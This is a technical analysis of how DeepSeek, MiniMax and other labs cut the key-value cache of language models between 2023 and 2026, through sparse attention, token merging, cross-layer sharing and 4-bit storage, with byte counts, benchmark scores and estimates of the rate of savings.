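| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
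| BBH (reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens (retrieval) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

Of 34 tests, the version trained from the start did better than full attention on 25. The converted version did better on 16 and worse on 15. Starting early therefore seems to help, as Yuan and colleagues argued, although conversion hurts performance only slightly. After further training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 72.0 for full attention. On HELMET, another set of long-context tests, it scored 45.9 against 46.5, and it scored 2.1 points lower than full attention on finding and ranking documents. Lai and colleagues acknowledge a remaining gap in long-context retrieval.

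Several of the obstacles from 2025 had become smaller. MSA selects tokens by content, so heads that search the whole text can still do so after conversion. The indexer only has to learn which tokens those heads attend to. MSA also keeps ordinary attention within the selected blocks, so it can reuse much of the existing software, and the team wrote its own GPU programs for the rest. The potential saving had also grown, because software agents now work with contexts of hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens.

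The problem of evaluation is less clearly solved. The published tests are again mostly standard benchmarks, and for agent tasks they measure only how well the model predicts the text, not whether it completes the tasks. MiniMax's decision to build M3 on the design is stronger evidence than the scores, since the company had previously rejected more efficient attention when quality suffered.

At a million tokens, MSA reduces attention compute 28.4-fold compared with GQA. On NVIDIA's H800 chips, Lai and colleagues measured a speed-up of 14.2 times in prefill and 7.6 times in decode. Decode speeds up less because it has to read the indexer keys. The test model's GQA cache holds 1,024 numbers per token and layer, and the 28.4-fold figure implies an indexer key of 128 numbers, one eighth as many. If both use the same number format, reading the indexer keys alone limits the saving in memory traffic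 to eightfold, close to the limit of 8.7 for DSA.

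## What was saved in 2026 by merging tokens and sharing the cache across layers?

DeepSeek released two designs in 2026 that store far less in the cache than its earlier ones. DeepSeek-V4, from April, merges the cache entries of neighboring tokens. At a million tokens, its larger version, V4-Pro, needs about a tenth of the cache of DeepSeek-V3.2, which combines MLA with sparse attention. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September, most layers reuse another layer's cache, and each cached number takes only 4 bits. It needs 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what the smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, needs. Both generations score well on tests, but DeepSeek changed the training data and the model sizes at the same time, so we can't tell from the scores how much the smaller cache reduced quality.

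### Merging every four tokens

V4 alternates between two kinds of attention layer. The first is Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA), which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes in detail:

1. For each token, the layer computes two vectors of 512 numbers. It also computes a score for every number in them.
2. The layer divides the text into blocks of four tokens. For each block, it takes the first vector of the block's own four tokens and the second vector of the four tokens before them, which makes eight vectors.
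3. For each of the 512 positions in the vectors, a softmax turns the eight scores into weights that add up to one. The layer averages the eight vectors under these weights and stores the result as a single cache entry.
4. An indexer like the one in V3.2 stores a short key for each merged entry and picks the entries with the highest scores, 512 in V4-Flash and 1,024 in V4-Pro.
5. All heads read the selected entries, using each one as both key and value.

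Each number in a merged entry has its own set of weights over the tokens, so merging can preserve more than a plain average would. If "Anna left the letter" is one block, the merged entry can take some of its numbers mostly from "Anna" and others mostly from "letter". Ignoring the previous block, if one number has the values 2, 6, 4 and 0 for the four tokens and the weights are 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, the merged value is 4.8, fairly close to the second token's 6. Because each entry also draws on the previous block, a phrase that crosses a block boundary still ends up in one entry.

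CSA discards the original entries after merging them, whereas Native Sparse Attention kept them alongside its summaries of stretches of text. Discarding them saves storage but is riskier, because later tokens cannot recover a detail lost in merging.

When one vector serves as both key and value, rotary position encoding rotates the value as well as the key. The output then depends on where the tokens are in the text, when it should depend only on how far apart they are. According to the developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, the layer corrects this by rotating the output back by the current token's position, which leaves only the distances.

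### Merging 128 tokens, and keeping the latest ones separate

The second kind of layer uses Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA), which merges every 128 tokens into one entry in much the same way, but without overlap between blocks. A text of 1,048,576 tokens becomes 8,192 entries, few enough for every head to attend to all of them, so HCA needs no indexer. The HCA layers cover the whole text coarsely, while the CSA layers attend to selected parts in more detail.

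A merged entry contains information from every token in its block, so a token in the middle of the block must not read it, or the model would see words it is supposed to predict. In an HCA layer, the 100th token of a text would have nothing to read. Both kinds of layer therefore also keep unmerged entries for the latest 128 tokens, which are usually the most relevant. In V4-Pro, this sliding window takes about 4.5 megabytes per conversation, however long the text.

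### A tenth of V3.2's cache

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% of V3.2's cache and 27% of its computation per new token. V4-Flash needs 7% of the cache and 10% of the computation. The V4 cache is about 2% of the size of a GQA-8 cache stored in 16-bit numbers.

These percentages reflect the number format as well as the merging. V4 stores most of each entry in 8 bits, the 64 numbers that encode position in 16 bits, and the indexer keys in 4 bits. The table separates the two effects for models with 61 layers, as in both V3.2 and V4-Pro. It excludes the sliding window and the scale factors of the 8-bit numbers. V3.2 is assumed to store most of its main cache in 8 bits too.

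| Design | Stored bytes per token, mixed formats | Stored bytes per token, all in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| GQA-8 | | 249,856 |
| V3.2 | 47,092 | 85,888 |
| V4-Pro | 4,970 | 9,848 |

V4-Pro has 30 CSA layers and 31 HCA layers. A CSA layer stores 576 bytes of main cache and 68 bytes of indexer key for every four tokens, or 161 bytes per token. An HCA layer stores 576 bytes for every 128 tokens, or 4.5 bytes per token. About half of the layers therefore store almost nothing, and the rest store a quarter as many entries as before.

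If both caches use 16-bit numbers, V4-Pro's is 8.7 times smaller than V3.2's, as vLLM's developers also calculate. Merging tokens therefore accounts for nearly all of the tenfold saving over V3.2. Smaller number formats contribute more to the saving over GQA-8. V4-Pro's cache is 50 times smaller than GQA-8's in the formats it actually uses, but only 25 times smaller if both designs use 16 bits.

With 47 CSA layers, 48 HCA layers and 16-bit numbers, the reference model would store 15,424 bytes per token. With MLA it stores 109,440 bytes, and V3.2's indexer would add 12,540.

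Computation falls less than the cache because the 27% covers the whole model, including the feed-forward layers. At a million tokens, V3.2's indexer does about 1.05 trillion operations per new token, since it scores every token in all 61 layers. V4-Pro's does about 0.13 trillion, because it scores a quarter as many entries in half as many layers. But V4-Pro also uses 49 billion parameters per token, up from 37 billion in V3.2, and applying them takes about 98 billion operations at any context length.

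### Sharing across layers in 2024

V4 still stores separate entries in every layer that reads distant text. Researchers tried to avoid this in 2024 with cross-layer attention, in which one layer computes keys and values and the next layer or layers reuse them. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the layers share only the keys and values, and each still has its own queries, attention weights and feed-forward network. Brandon, Mishra and colleagues halved the cache of MQA models this way, with nearly the same accuracy, in *Reducing Transformer Key-Value Cache Size with Cross-Layer Attention* (2024).

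In *MLKV*, Zuhri, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) tested how far this can go. They converted a small model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer into several versions with the same total number of parameters, using the method Ainslie and colleagues used for GQA. Accuracy is the average of four tests.

| Version | Sets of keys and values in the whole model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, multi-head | 144 | 52.8 |
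| GQA | 48 | 50.2 |
| Shared across layers | 48 | 49.3 |
| MQA | 12 | 49.4 |
| Shared across layers | 12 | 48.8 |
| Shared across layers | 6 | 49.1 |
| Shared across layers | 4 | 47.3 |
| Shared across layers | 2 | 46.8 |
| Shared across layers | 1 | 41.1 |

At the same cache size, sharing across layers did slightly worse than sharing within a layer. It was useful mainly for making the cache smaller than MQA's. The model lost only 0.4 points with six sets of keys and values, half as many as MQA uses, but became practically unusable when all 12 layers shared a single set. In a larger model with 410 million parameters, using half as many sets as MQA lowered the score from 54.8 to 54.0.

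Zuhri and colleagues found that sharing the cache across layers did not significantly increase speed at a given batch size. Each layer still has to fetch the keys and values it uses, even if another layer uses the same ones. Sharing therefore reduces how much is stored but not, by itself, how much is read, whereas sparse attention reduces reading but not storage.

In *You Only Cache Once*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe YOCO, a model whose lower part produces one long-range cache that all the upper layers read. This also speeds up prefill, because the model can fill the cache without running the prompt through the upper layers. They report that YOCO compared favorably with an ordinary Transformer as they increased model size and training data.

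At least one design combined several kinds of saving before 2026. *A Survey on Large Language Model Acceleration based on KV Cache Management* (2024) describes CLLA, which makes cache entries smaller, shares them across layers and stores each number in fewer bits.

### Four layers store the cache for 38

V4.1-Flash has 40 layers. The first two attend only to the sliding window. The other 38 also read distant text, but only four of them store entries for it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives each of the 38 layers one of three modes:

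- **Full.** The layer computes and stores its own entries and indexer keys, and selects 512 entries to read.
- **Reindex.** The layer uses the entries and indexer keys of an earlier layer, but scores them with its own queries and makes its own selection.
- **Reuse.** The layer uses both the entries and the selection of an earlier layer.

In all three modes, the layer computes its own queries and keeps its own sliding window, so two layers can read the same entry for "letter" and use it differently.

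| Layers | Arrangement | Tokens per entry | Layers that store entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Sliding window only | | 0 |
| 3–20 | Three groups of one Full and five Reuse layers | 2 | 3 |
| 21–40 | One Full and three Reuse layers, then four groups of one Reindex and three Reuse layers | 1 | 1 |

The last 20 layers share a single set of entries, whereas 12 layers were too many in the small model of Zuhri and colleagues. Sharing across so many layers may work in V4.1 because its layers have their own sliding windows and the Reindex layers can choose different entries. It may also help that DeepSeek trained the model with sharing from the start, on 45 trillion tokens, rather than converting a finished model.

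Scoring the whole text in every Reindex layer would take a lot of computation, so the first layer of the upper half picks 2,048 blocks of eight tokens, and the four Reindex layers search only these 16,384 candidates. DeepSeek calculates that generating a token takes only a quarter more computation with a context of a million tokens than with one of 4,000, if low-precision operations are given less weight.

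### Reading the prompt with half the model

V4.1 is divided into two halves, as in YOCO. DeepSeek calls the lower 20 layers a causal encoder and the upper 20 a decoder. "Causal" means each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The decoder computes its long-range cache entries from the encoder's final output, so most prompt tokens need to pass through only the encoder during prefill. This reduces the parameters used per token to 8 billion in prefill, compared with 16 billion in decode.

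The model cannot skip the upper half completely because each upper layer computes its sliding window from its own input. The final part of the prompt still has to pass through all 40 layers.

V4.1's arrangement nearly halves the computation needed for prefill, in addition to shrinking the cache. MLA left prefill computation about the same. The reduction matters most for software agents, which read far more text than they write.

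### Four bits per number

V4 already stored its indexer keys in 4 bits, and V4.1 does the same with the main entries. A number in this format can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, so each group of 16 numbers shares a one-byte scale factor. Suppose the largest number in a group is 9 and the scale factor is 1.5. The number 4.1 then becomes 4.1 / 1.5 = 2.7, which rounds to 3, and the chip reads it back as 4.5.

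Errors of this size could easily harm a model trained without them. DeepSeek simulated the rounding during the later stages of training so that the model could adapt. It kept 8 bits for the sliding windows, which are more sensitive to rounding. The chip converts the numbers back to a more precise format before it computes attention, so the smaller format saves memory and read traffic but no arithmetic.

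### How 890 bytes comes about

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives 890 bytes per token as a total. The formats and the layer arrangement reproduce it exactly:

- Main entry: 512 numbers at 4 bits are 256 bytes, and one scale byte for every 16 numbers adds 32, which makes 288 bytes.
- Indexer key: 128 numbers at 4 bits are 64 bytes, and one scale byte for every 32 numbers adds 4, which makes 68 bytes.
- Number of entries: three encoder layers store one entry for every two tokens and one decoder layer stores one for every token, which makes 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token.

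stored bytes per token = 2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890

A text of 1,048,576 tokens takes 933 megabytes, plus a few megabytes for the sliding windows. The same calculation for V4-Flash shows where the fourfold saving comes from:

| | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that read distant text | 41 | 38 |
| Layers that store entries for it | 41 | 4 |
| Tokens per entry | 4 or 128 | 2 or 1 |
| Entries stored per token | 5.4 | 2.5 |
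| Bytes per entry, including any indexer key | 644 or 576 | 356 |
| Stored bytes per token | about 3,470 | 890 |

V4.1 stores 2.2 times fewer entries per token, and the 4-bit format makes the cache another 1.8 times smaller. The 4-bit format therefore accounts for almost half of the saving on a log scale.

Sharing across layers saved much more than a factor of 2.2, but DeepSeek used most of that saving to merge fewer tokens. If all 38 layers of V4.1 stored their own entries, they would store 29 per token instead of 2.5. The upper half of the layers no longer merges tokens and can look up individual words far back in the text. The savings from merging and sharing therefore do not simply multiply across the two generations, because sharing partly replaced merging.

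Read traffic fell less than storage. At a million tokens, V4-Flash fetches about 480 megabytes per new token and V4.1-Flash about 190, a reduction by a factor of 2.5, compared with 3.9 for stored bytes. Most of the remaining traffic is indexer keys, as in V3.2.

### Rebuilding the sliding window

AI services also keep caches on disk so a model does not have to reread a document when a user or an agent returns to it. In V4, sliding-window entries made up nearly half of this stored data, even though DeepSeek saved them only at the end of each prompt and each answer.

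For V4.1, DeepSeek stopped writing the window's entries to disk. It keeps them in the servers' main memory for a few minutes, long enough for most active conversations. If a user returns later, the model has to rebuild the window. Doing so exactly takes a lot of computation, because the entries in each layer depend on the previous 128 tokens in the layer below, whose entries depend on 128 more, and so on. For the 20 encoder layers, that means reprocessing the last 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens.

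DeepSeek instead reprocesses only the last 128 tokens and ignores the influence of earlier windows, a method it calls bounded replay. The result is slightly wrong, but the model can still read the stored long-range entries. Not storing the windows almost halves the data on disk, and the smaller long-range entries cut the remaining data to a quarter, so V4.1 needs about one eighth of the disk space V4-Flash does.

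The same shortcut speeds up prefill, since only the last 128 tokens of the prompt must pass through the upper half. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* reports an outside test by the developers of SGLang, another program for running models. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, replay in the upper half made prefill 1.56 times as fast on eight H200 chips and 1.37 times as fast on four newer GB300s. On 2026 AIME mathematics competition problems, the model got 453 of 480 answers right both with and without replay. This is weak evidence about long documents, because AIME problems are only about a paragraph long and replay leaves out little of the prompt.

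### Other designs that save across layers

Other teams also worked on savings across layers in 2026, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* compares three of their designs with its own. IndexCache reuses one layer's selection of tokens in other layers, and YOIO computes a single selection for the whole model. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 does something similar in groups of four layers. Sharing a selection saves computation, but every layer still stores its own keys and values. HySparse does save storage, because its layers with sparse attention reuse the cache of layers with full attention.

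Linear attention, which MiniMax had used in an earlier model, goes further by replacing a layer's growing cache with a fixed-size summary. If three of every four layers use linear attention, the cache for a long text shrinks to about a quarter. Kimi Linear, a 2025 model from Moonshot, uses this ratio, with MLA in the remaining layers. In the reference model, MLA in 24 of the 95 layers would take 27,648 bytes per token in 16-bit numbers, 1.8 times as much as V4's arrangement. The two approaches lose different information because a linear layer has to fit the entire text into its summary, whereas a CSA layer merges only neighboring tokens and can still pick out a passage.

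### What the scores can and cannot show

DeepSeek tested its base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, on LongBench-V2, a set of about 500 multiple-choice questions about long texts. The table also includes results on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and HumanEval, a test of programming.

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion | 552 billion |
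| Parameters used per written token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion | 16 billion |
| Stored bytes per token | 47,000 | 3,500 | 5,000 | 890 |
| LongBench-V2 | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 45.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| HumanEval | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |

V4-Flash scores higher on long texts than V3.2, with less than half the parameters and 7% of the cache. V4.1-Flash scores about the same as V4-Flash, since the 0.5-point gap is only two or three questions. So merging tokens and sharing the cache do not ruin a model's ability to use long texts.

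V4.1-Flash beats V4-Pro on general knowledge and programming but scores 6.3 points lower on LongBench-V2, which tests performance on long texts. The smaller cache could be the cause, but so could the number of parameters, since V4-Pro has about three times as many. V4.1-Flash also scores 13 points lower on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall with short questions. The cache hardly matters there, so the difference in parameters may explain both gaps.

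The scores cannot separate these effects, because DeepSeek changed too much at once. V4 came with new training data, a different training method and new connections between layers. V4.1 added images, more data and a lookup table with 196 billion parameters. A clean test would be to train the same model on the same data with and without the smaller cache, as Zadouri and colleagues did for MLA. DeepSeek states that 4-bit storage and replay do very little harm, but gives no figures for either.

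Training alone can change scores a lot. In October 2026 DeepSeek released new weights for V4.1-Flash with the same architecture. vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists a rise from 31.2 to 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and from 36.8 to 42.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Gains of that size could easily hide a loss of a few points from a smaller cache.

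DeepSeek also published V4's results on more demanding tests at the full million tokens. On MRCR, which tests retrieval from long texts, V4-Pro scored 83.5, compared with 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. The models ranked in the same order on CorpusQA, which is closer to real use, with 62.0 for V4-Pro, 53.8 for Gemini and 71.7 for Claude.

In Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro's accuracy on a version of MRCR with eight hidden items stayed above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but fell to 0.59 at a million. The score of 83.5 may therefore be an average over several lengths or easier versions. Retrieval gets worse in very long texts, but other models have the same problem, and no version of V4-Pro without merging exists for comparison. DeepSeek's evaluation of V4.1-Flash includes neither MRCR nor CorpusQA, although its cache is much smaller.

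DeepSeek (2026) announced at release that it would phase out V4-Pro and send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from September 14, until a larger V4.1 model was ready. It probably would not do this if customers got much worse results on long documents, but it also had a financial reason to switch, since V4.1-Flash is much cheaper to run. Standard tests missed the weaknesses of MiniMax's linear attention, which is a reason for caution here. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* warns that wrong selections and inexact replay could still reduce quality in untested cases.

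## Did the savings get smaller from step to step?

The savings did not get steadily smaller. In the models that DeepSeek has released since 2023, the cache per token shrank by a factor of 5.5, then 1.5, then 14, then 3.9. The record looks much less favorable if it starts with MQA in 2019, because MQA's cache was already so small that DeepSeek's models did not have a clearly smaller one until 2026.

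### Two series

The first series applies each design to the reference model, so only the design changes. Halving the cache is a twofold saving, and a negative rate means the cache grew.

| Design | Published | Stored bytes per token | Change from the previous design | Halvings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | June 2017 | 3,112,960 | | |
| MQA | November 2019 | 48,640 | 64-fold smaller | 2.5 |
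| GQA-8 | May 2023 | 389,120 | 8-fold larger | −0.9 |
| MLA | May 2024 | 109,440 | 3.6-fold smaller | 1.8 |

The second series follows DeepSeek's released models. The first large one, with 67 billion parameters, has the shape of the reference model and uses GQA-8, so the series starts at 389,120 bytes. The later models also differ in layer count and number format.

| Model | Released | Stored bytes per token | Saving over the previous model | Halvings | Halvings per year |
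|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B | November 2023 | 389,120 | | | |
| V3 | December 2024 | 70,272 | 5.5-fold | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| V3.2 | September 2025 | 48,068 | 1.5-fold | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | about 3,500 | 13.7-fold | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 890 | 3.9-fold | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Whole series | 34 months | | 437-fold | 8.8 | 3.1 |

The figure for V3.2 depends on the storage format. In the format that vLLM (2025) describes, each layer uses 656 bytes per token: 512 for the content in 8-bit numbers, 16 for scale factors and 128 for position, which stays in 16 bits for accuracy. The indexer key adds 132 bytes, which brings the total to 788 bytes per layer, or 48,068 bytes per token across 61 layers.

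V3's figure assumes 16-bit numbers. With 16 bits for both models, Raschka's *kv cache calculations* gives 85,888 bytes for V3.2, 22% more than for V3. The whole 1.5-fold saving of 2025 therefore came from the number format.

The result also depends on using V4-Flash, a much smaller model than V3.2. With V4-Pro instead, at about 5,000 bytes, the last two steps would be 9.6-fold and 5.6-fold. The savings would still jump in April 2026, but the drop afterwards would be smaller.

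DeepSeek's releases also came closer together, 13 months apart at first and 5 months apart at the end, which left less time for a large step. The cache halved about 1.6 times a year from November 2023 to September 2025, and 5.8 times in the following twelve months. The rates for single steps are less reliable than these averages. For example, MLA first appeared in DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, so dating it by V3 makes that step look less than half as fast as it was.

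All these figures are for long texts and leave out the fixed-size sliding windows of the 2026 models. V4.1-Flash's windows need about 3 megabytes, nearly as much as its long-range entries for 4,000 tokens. With the windows included, its cache at that length is about 240 times smaller than the 67B model's, rather than 437 times.

### What the starting point changes

V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes can be compared with any of the earlier designs:

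| Starting point | Stored bytes per token | Saving up to V4.1-Flash | Years | Halvings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head, 2017 | 3,112,960 | 3,498-fold | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| MQA, 2019 | 48,640 | 55-fold | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| GQA-8 in DeepSeek 67B, 2023 | 389,120 | 437-fold | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The saving is smaller when measured from 2019 than from 2023 because GQA-8, which came in between, made the cache 8 times as large as MQA's. DeepSeek's series begins just after the industry had accepted this larger cache in return for better quality, and its early steps partly reversed the increase. Even with 8-bit numbers, V3.2's 48,068 bytes only matched what MQA would have stored in the reference model six years earlier.

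The 437-fold figure measures how much cache memory an operator saved by moving from DeepSeek's first large model to V4.1-Flash. The 55-fold figure better measures how much further researchers have cut the cache since MQA, which had the smallest cache in 2019 but did not match the quality of multi-head attention.

The 67B model is also unusually deep for its size. Llama-3-70B has about as many parameters but only 80 layers. If we started from its 327,680 bytes instead, the saving would be 368-fold.

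DeepSeek is also well ahead of other laboratories. V4.1-Flash would need 3,200 bytes per token if it used 16-bit numbers throughout. By Raschka's count in the same format, Mistral Large 4 needs 82,688 and LongCat-2.5 needs 97,280. Zhipu's models went from 376,832 bytes in GLM-4.5 to 109,824 in GLM-5, 95,232 in GLM-5.2 and 11,968 in GLM-5.3-Flash. The reductions were 3.4-fold, 1.2-fold and 8.0-fold, so the largest again came late in the series. But part of the last reduction is due to GLM-5.3-Flash having only 11 layers whose cache grows with the text, compared with 78 in GLM-5.2.

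### Where the 437-fold saving came from

Five changes multiply to the total:

- **Fewer layers.** The model went from 95 layers to 40, a factor of 2.4.
- **Sharing between layers.** Only 4 of the 40 layers store long-range entries, a factor of 10.
- **Token merging.** Those four layers store 2.5 entries per token between them instead of 4, a factor of 1.6.
- **Smaller entries.** GQA-8 stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. An entry in V4.1-Flash has 640, including the indexer key, a factor of 3.2.
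- **Fewer bits.** Those 640 numbers would take 1,280 bytes in 16-bit format and take 356 in V4.1-Flash's formats, a factor of 3.6.

The next table splits each step the same way. A number below 1 means the change made the cache larger. The last column is the product of the numbers for sharing, merging and entry size, the three changes that belong to attention design.

| Step | Fewer layers | Sharing | Merging | Smaller entries | Fewer bits | All five | Attention design |
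|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67B to V3 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 3.6 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| V3 to V3.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| V3.2 to V4-Flash | 1.4 | 1.05 | 7.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 13.7 | 8.8 |
| V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash | 1.1 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Whole series | 2.4 | 10 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 437 | 51 |

Attention design accounts for about a 51-fold reduction, or 5.7 of the 8.8 halvings. DeepSeek could have built a shallower model or stored its numbers in fewer bits without changing how attention works.

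In this table, attention design contributed only a factor of 2.0 in the last step, although V4.1-Flash's cache is 3.9 times smaller than V4-Flash's, because DeepSeek used most of the gain from sharing to merge fewer tokens. Using V4-Pro instead of V4-Flash gives almost the same estimates for attention design, with factors of 8.7 and 2.0 in the last two steps.

What counts as "attention design" is partly a convention, though. If a model with 95 layers could also work with four shared stores, the saving from fewer layers would count as a saving from sharing, and attention design would account for a 122-fold saving. Nobody has published a test of this.

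Reducing the number of bits also took some research. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* compares several formats of about four bits. The one DeepSeek chose resembles a format from NVIDIA but leaves out a second scale factor. DeepSeek could drop it because the model normalizes each entry before storing it, which keeps every number below about 23, well within the format's maximum of 2,688.

### Read traffic and arithmetic

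Counting only stored bytes understates the savings from the 2025 step, because sparse attention reduces reading and arithmetic but not storage. The table below gives storage, reading and arithmetic at 128,000 tokens. The row for the 67B model is hypothetical because DeepSeek built that model for much shorter texts.

| Model | Stored bytes per token | Read per new token | Attention operations per new token |
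|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B | 389,120 | 49.8 GB | 399 billion |
| V3 | 70,272 | 9.0 GB | 2,175 billion |
| V3.2 | 48,068 | 1.1 GB | 163 billion |
| V4-Flash | about 3,500 | 0.067 GB | 16 billion |
| V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.035 GB | 6.4 billion |

The savings from step to step are:

| Step | Storage | Read traffic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67B to V3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| V3 to V3.2 | 1.5 | 8.1 | 13 |
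| V3.2 to V4-Flash | 13.7 | 17 | 10 |
| V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

V3.2 brought the smallest saving in storage and the largest in arithmetic. Part of its 8.1-fold saving in traffic comes from the switch to 8-bit numbers. If V3 had used the same format, the saving would have been 4.6-fold.

The first step, by contrast, increased arithmetic by a factor of 5.5. V3 has twice as many heads as the 67B model, and under MLA each head requires about four times as much arithmetic per cached token. V3.2 then cut arithmetic by a factor of 13, so the two steps together reduced it by a factor of about 2.4.

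Longer texts would add little to the 13-fold saving, because the indexer still has to score every token. At 128,000 tokens the indexer already accounts for nearly 80% of V3.2's attention arithmetic, and the saving over V3 can never exceed 17-fold.

The step to V4-Flash gave the largest or second-largest saving on every measure. The latest step, to V4.1-Flash, gave the smallest of the four savings in read traffic, at 1.9-fold, although this rises to 2.5-fold at a million tokens. Its storage saving was larger than that of the 2025 step.

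### Why speed-ups cannot be multiplied

The speed-ups that developers report can't be multiplied into a meaningful total, because they don't each use the previous design as the baseline. Shazeer measured a 12-fold gain for MQA, Ainslie and colleagues 5.4-fold for GQA-8, and Lai and colleagues 7.6-fold for MiniMax's sparse attention, while Yuan and colleagues calculated 11.6-fold for Native Sparse Attention. The gain for GQA-8 is over multi-head attention, not MQA, and both sparse designs are compared with full attention using GQA. Multiplying the four gains gives about 5,700, but this counts the same kind of saving twice.

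A chain of speed-ups would be unreliable even with the right baselines, because the same change in design can produce very different gains. V3 and V3.2 illustrate this. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token, and V3.2 has the same structure apart from its attention. Suppose each parameter takes one byte and memory traffic alone sets the speed:

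| Users at once | Context per user | Traffic per step, V3 | Traffic per step, V3.2 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128,000 tokens | 46 GB | 38 GB | 1.2 |
| 256 | 4,000 tokens | 743 GB | 700 GB | 1.06 |
| 256 | 128,000 tokens | 2,974 GB | 956 GB | 3.1 |

Different tokens use different parameters, so with 256 users the chips have to fetch nearly all of them at every step. V3.2 is therefore either 6% faster than V3 or three times as fast, depending on the batch and the context length. Shazeer timed sequences of 128 tokens in 2019, and Lai and colleagues timed a million tokens in 2026.

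Hardware and software also differ. NVIDIA reports that V4-Pro delivers 30 times as much performance per watt on its GB200 system as on the older H200, at similar speeds for each user, with no change to the model or its attention design. vLLM's developers made individual operations in V4's attention between 1.4 and 20 times as fast by combining small GPU programs. DeepSeek's published costs for V3.2 assume H800 chips rented at $2 an hour, as fahmindra notes, and would change with either the chip or the price.

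Byte and operation counts avoid most of this because they follow from the design, but they don't measure how good the model is.

### Allowing for quality

Raschka lists xLSTM 7B at zero bytes of cache per token, because it has no attention layers and keeps a fixed-size summary of the text. No later design could use fewer bytes per token, so a saving is only informative if the model stays about as good. This condition changes the order of the steps.

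The next table uses the reference model again, with 16-bit numbers throughout. The V4.1 figures rest on the assumption that a 95-layer model would share its cache in the same proportion as a 40-layer one. One column compares each design's cache with the smallest among all earlier designs. The other makes the same comparison but leaves out MQA because of its lower quality.

| Design | Year | Stored bytes per token | Saving over the smallest earlier cache | Same, without MQA |
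|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQA | 2019 | 48,640 | 64 | |
| GQA-8 | 2023 | 389,120 | none | 8 |
| MLA | 2024 | 109,440 | none | 3.6 |
| MLA with DeepSeek's indexer | 2025 | 133,760 | none | none |
| V4 | 2026 | 15,424 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| V4.1 | 2026 | about 7,600 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If MQA is included, the savings shrink from 64 to 3.2 to 2.0. Without it, they are 8, 3.6, 7.1 and 2.0, which is not a steady decline. GQA-8 changes from a step backwards into the largest saving, with V4 a close second. Much of the case for shrinking savings therefore depends on MQA, a single design from 2019.

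Most developers turned MQA down, but a model about 10% larger could make up for the lost quality. Even if the cache also grew by 10%, it would still be 58 times smaller than with multi-head attention. It therefore seems wrong to ignore MQA's savings entirely, and the early savings were probably larger than the last column shows.

The two most recent steps are the least certain, because V4 and V4.1 lack the controlled tests that exist for GQA and MLA. DeepSeek (2026) states that V4.1-Flash did better than V4-Pro in tests by multiple parties, but it doesn't name the parties or give their results. If a controlled test found that sharing the cache across layers lowers quality, the 2.0 for V4.1 would overstate its saving, and the latest step would look even weaker.

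## How much more research effort did the later steps take?

Even if savings stay the same size, they are getting harder to find if each one takes more work than the last. Total research effort on the cache has probably grown about sevenfold since late 2023 (plausible range 3- to 13-fold) and about a hundredfold since 2019 (plausible range 16- to 520-fold). These estimates are rough because no laboratory publishes how many people or chips it assigned to attention.

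### Names on the papers

Shazeer wrote the MQA paper alone, six people wrote the GQA paper, and fifteen wrote the Native Sparse Attention paper. The number of authors grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year from November 2019 to February 2025. Three papers are weak evidence of a trend, and the amount of work per author can vary widely. For example, Shazeer's experiments ran on two existing software libraries, and the author count excludes most of the people who built them.

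The later lists, unlike the earlier ones, include many people who did not work on attention. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* names about 465 people under research and engineering, and *DeepSeek-V4* about 270. Their work included collecting data, training the models, building test environments for software agents and running the computing clusters. The increase from 270 to 465 within five months is weak evidence of more work on attention, since V4.1 also added images and a much larger program of agent training.

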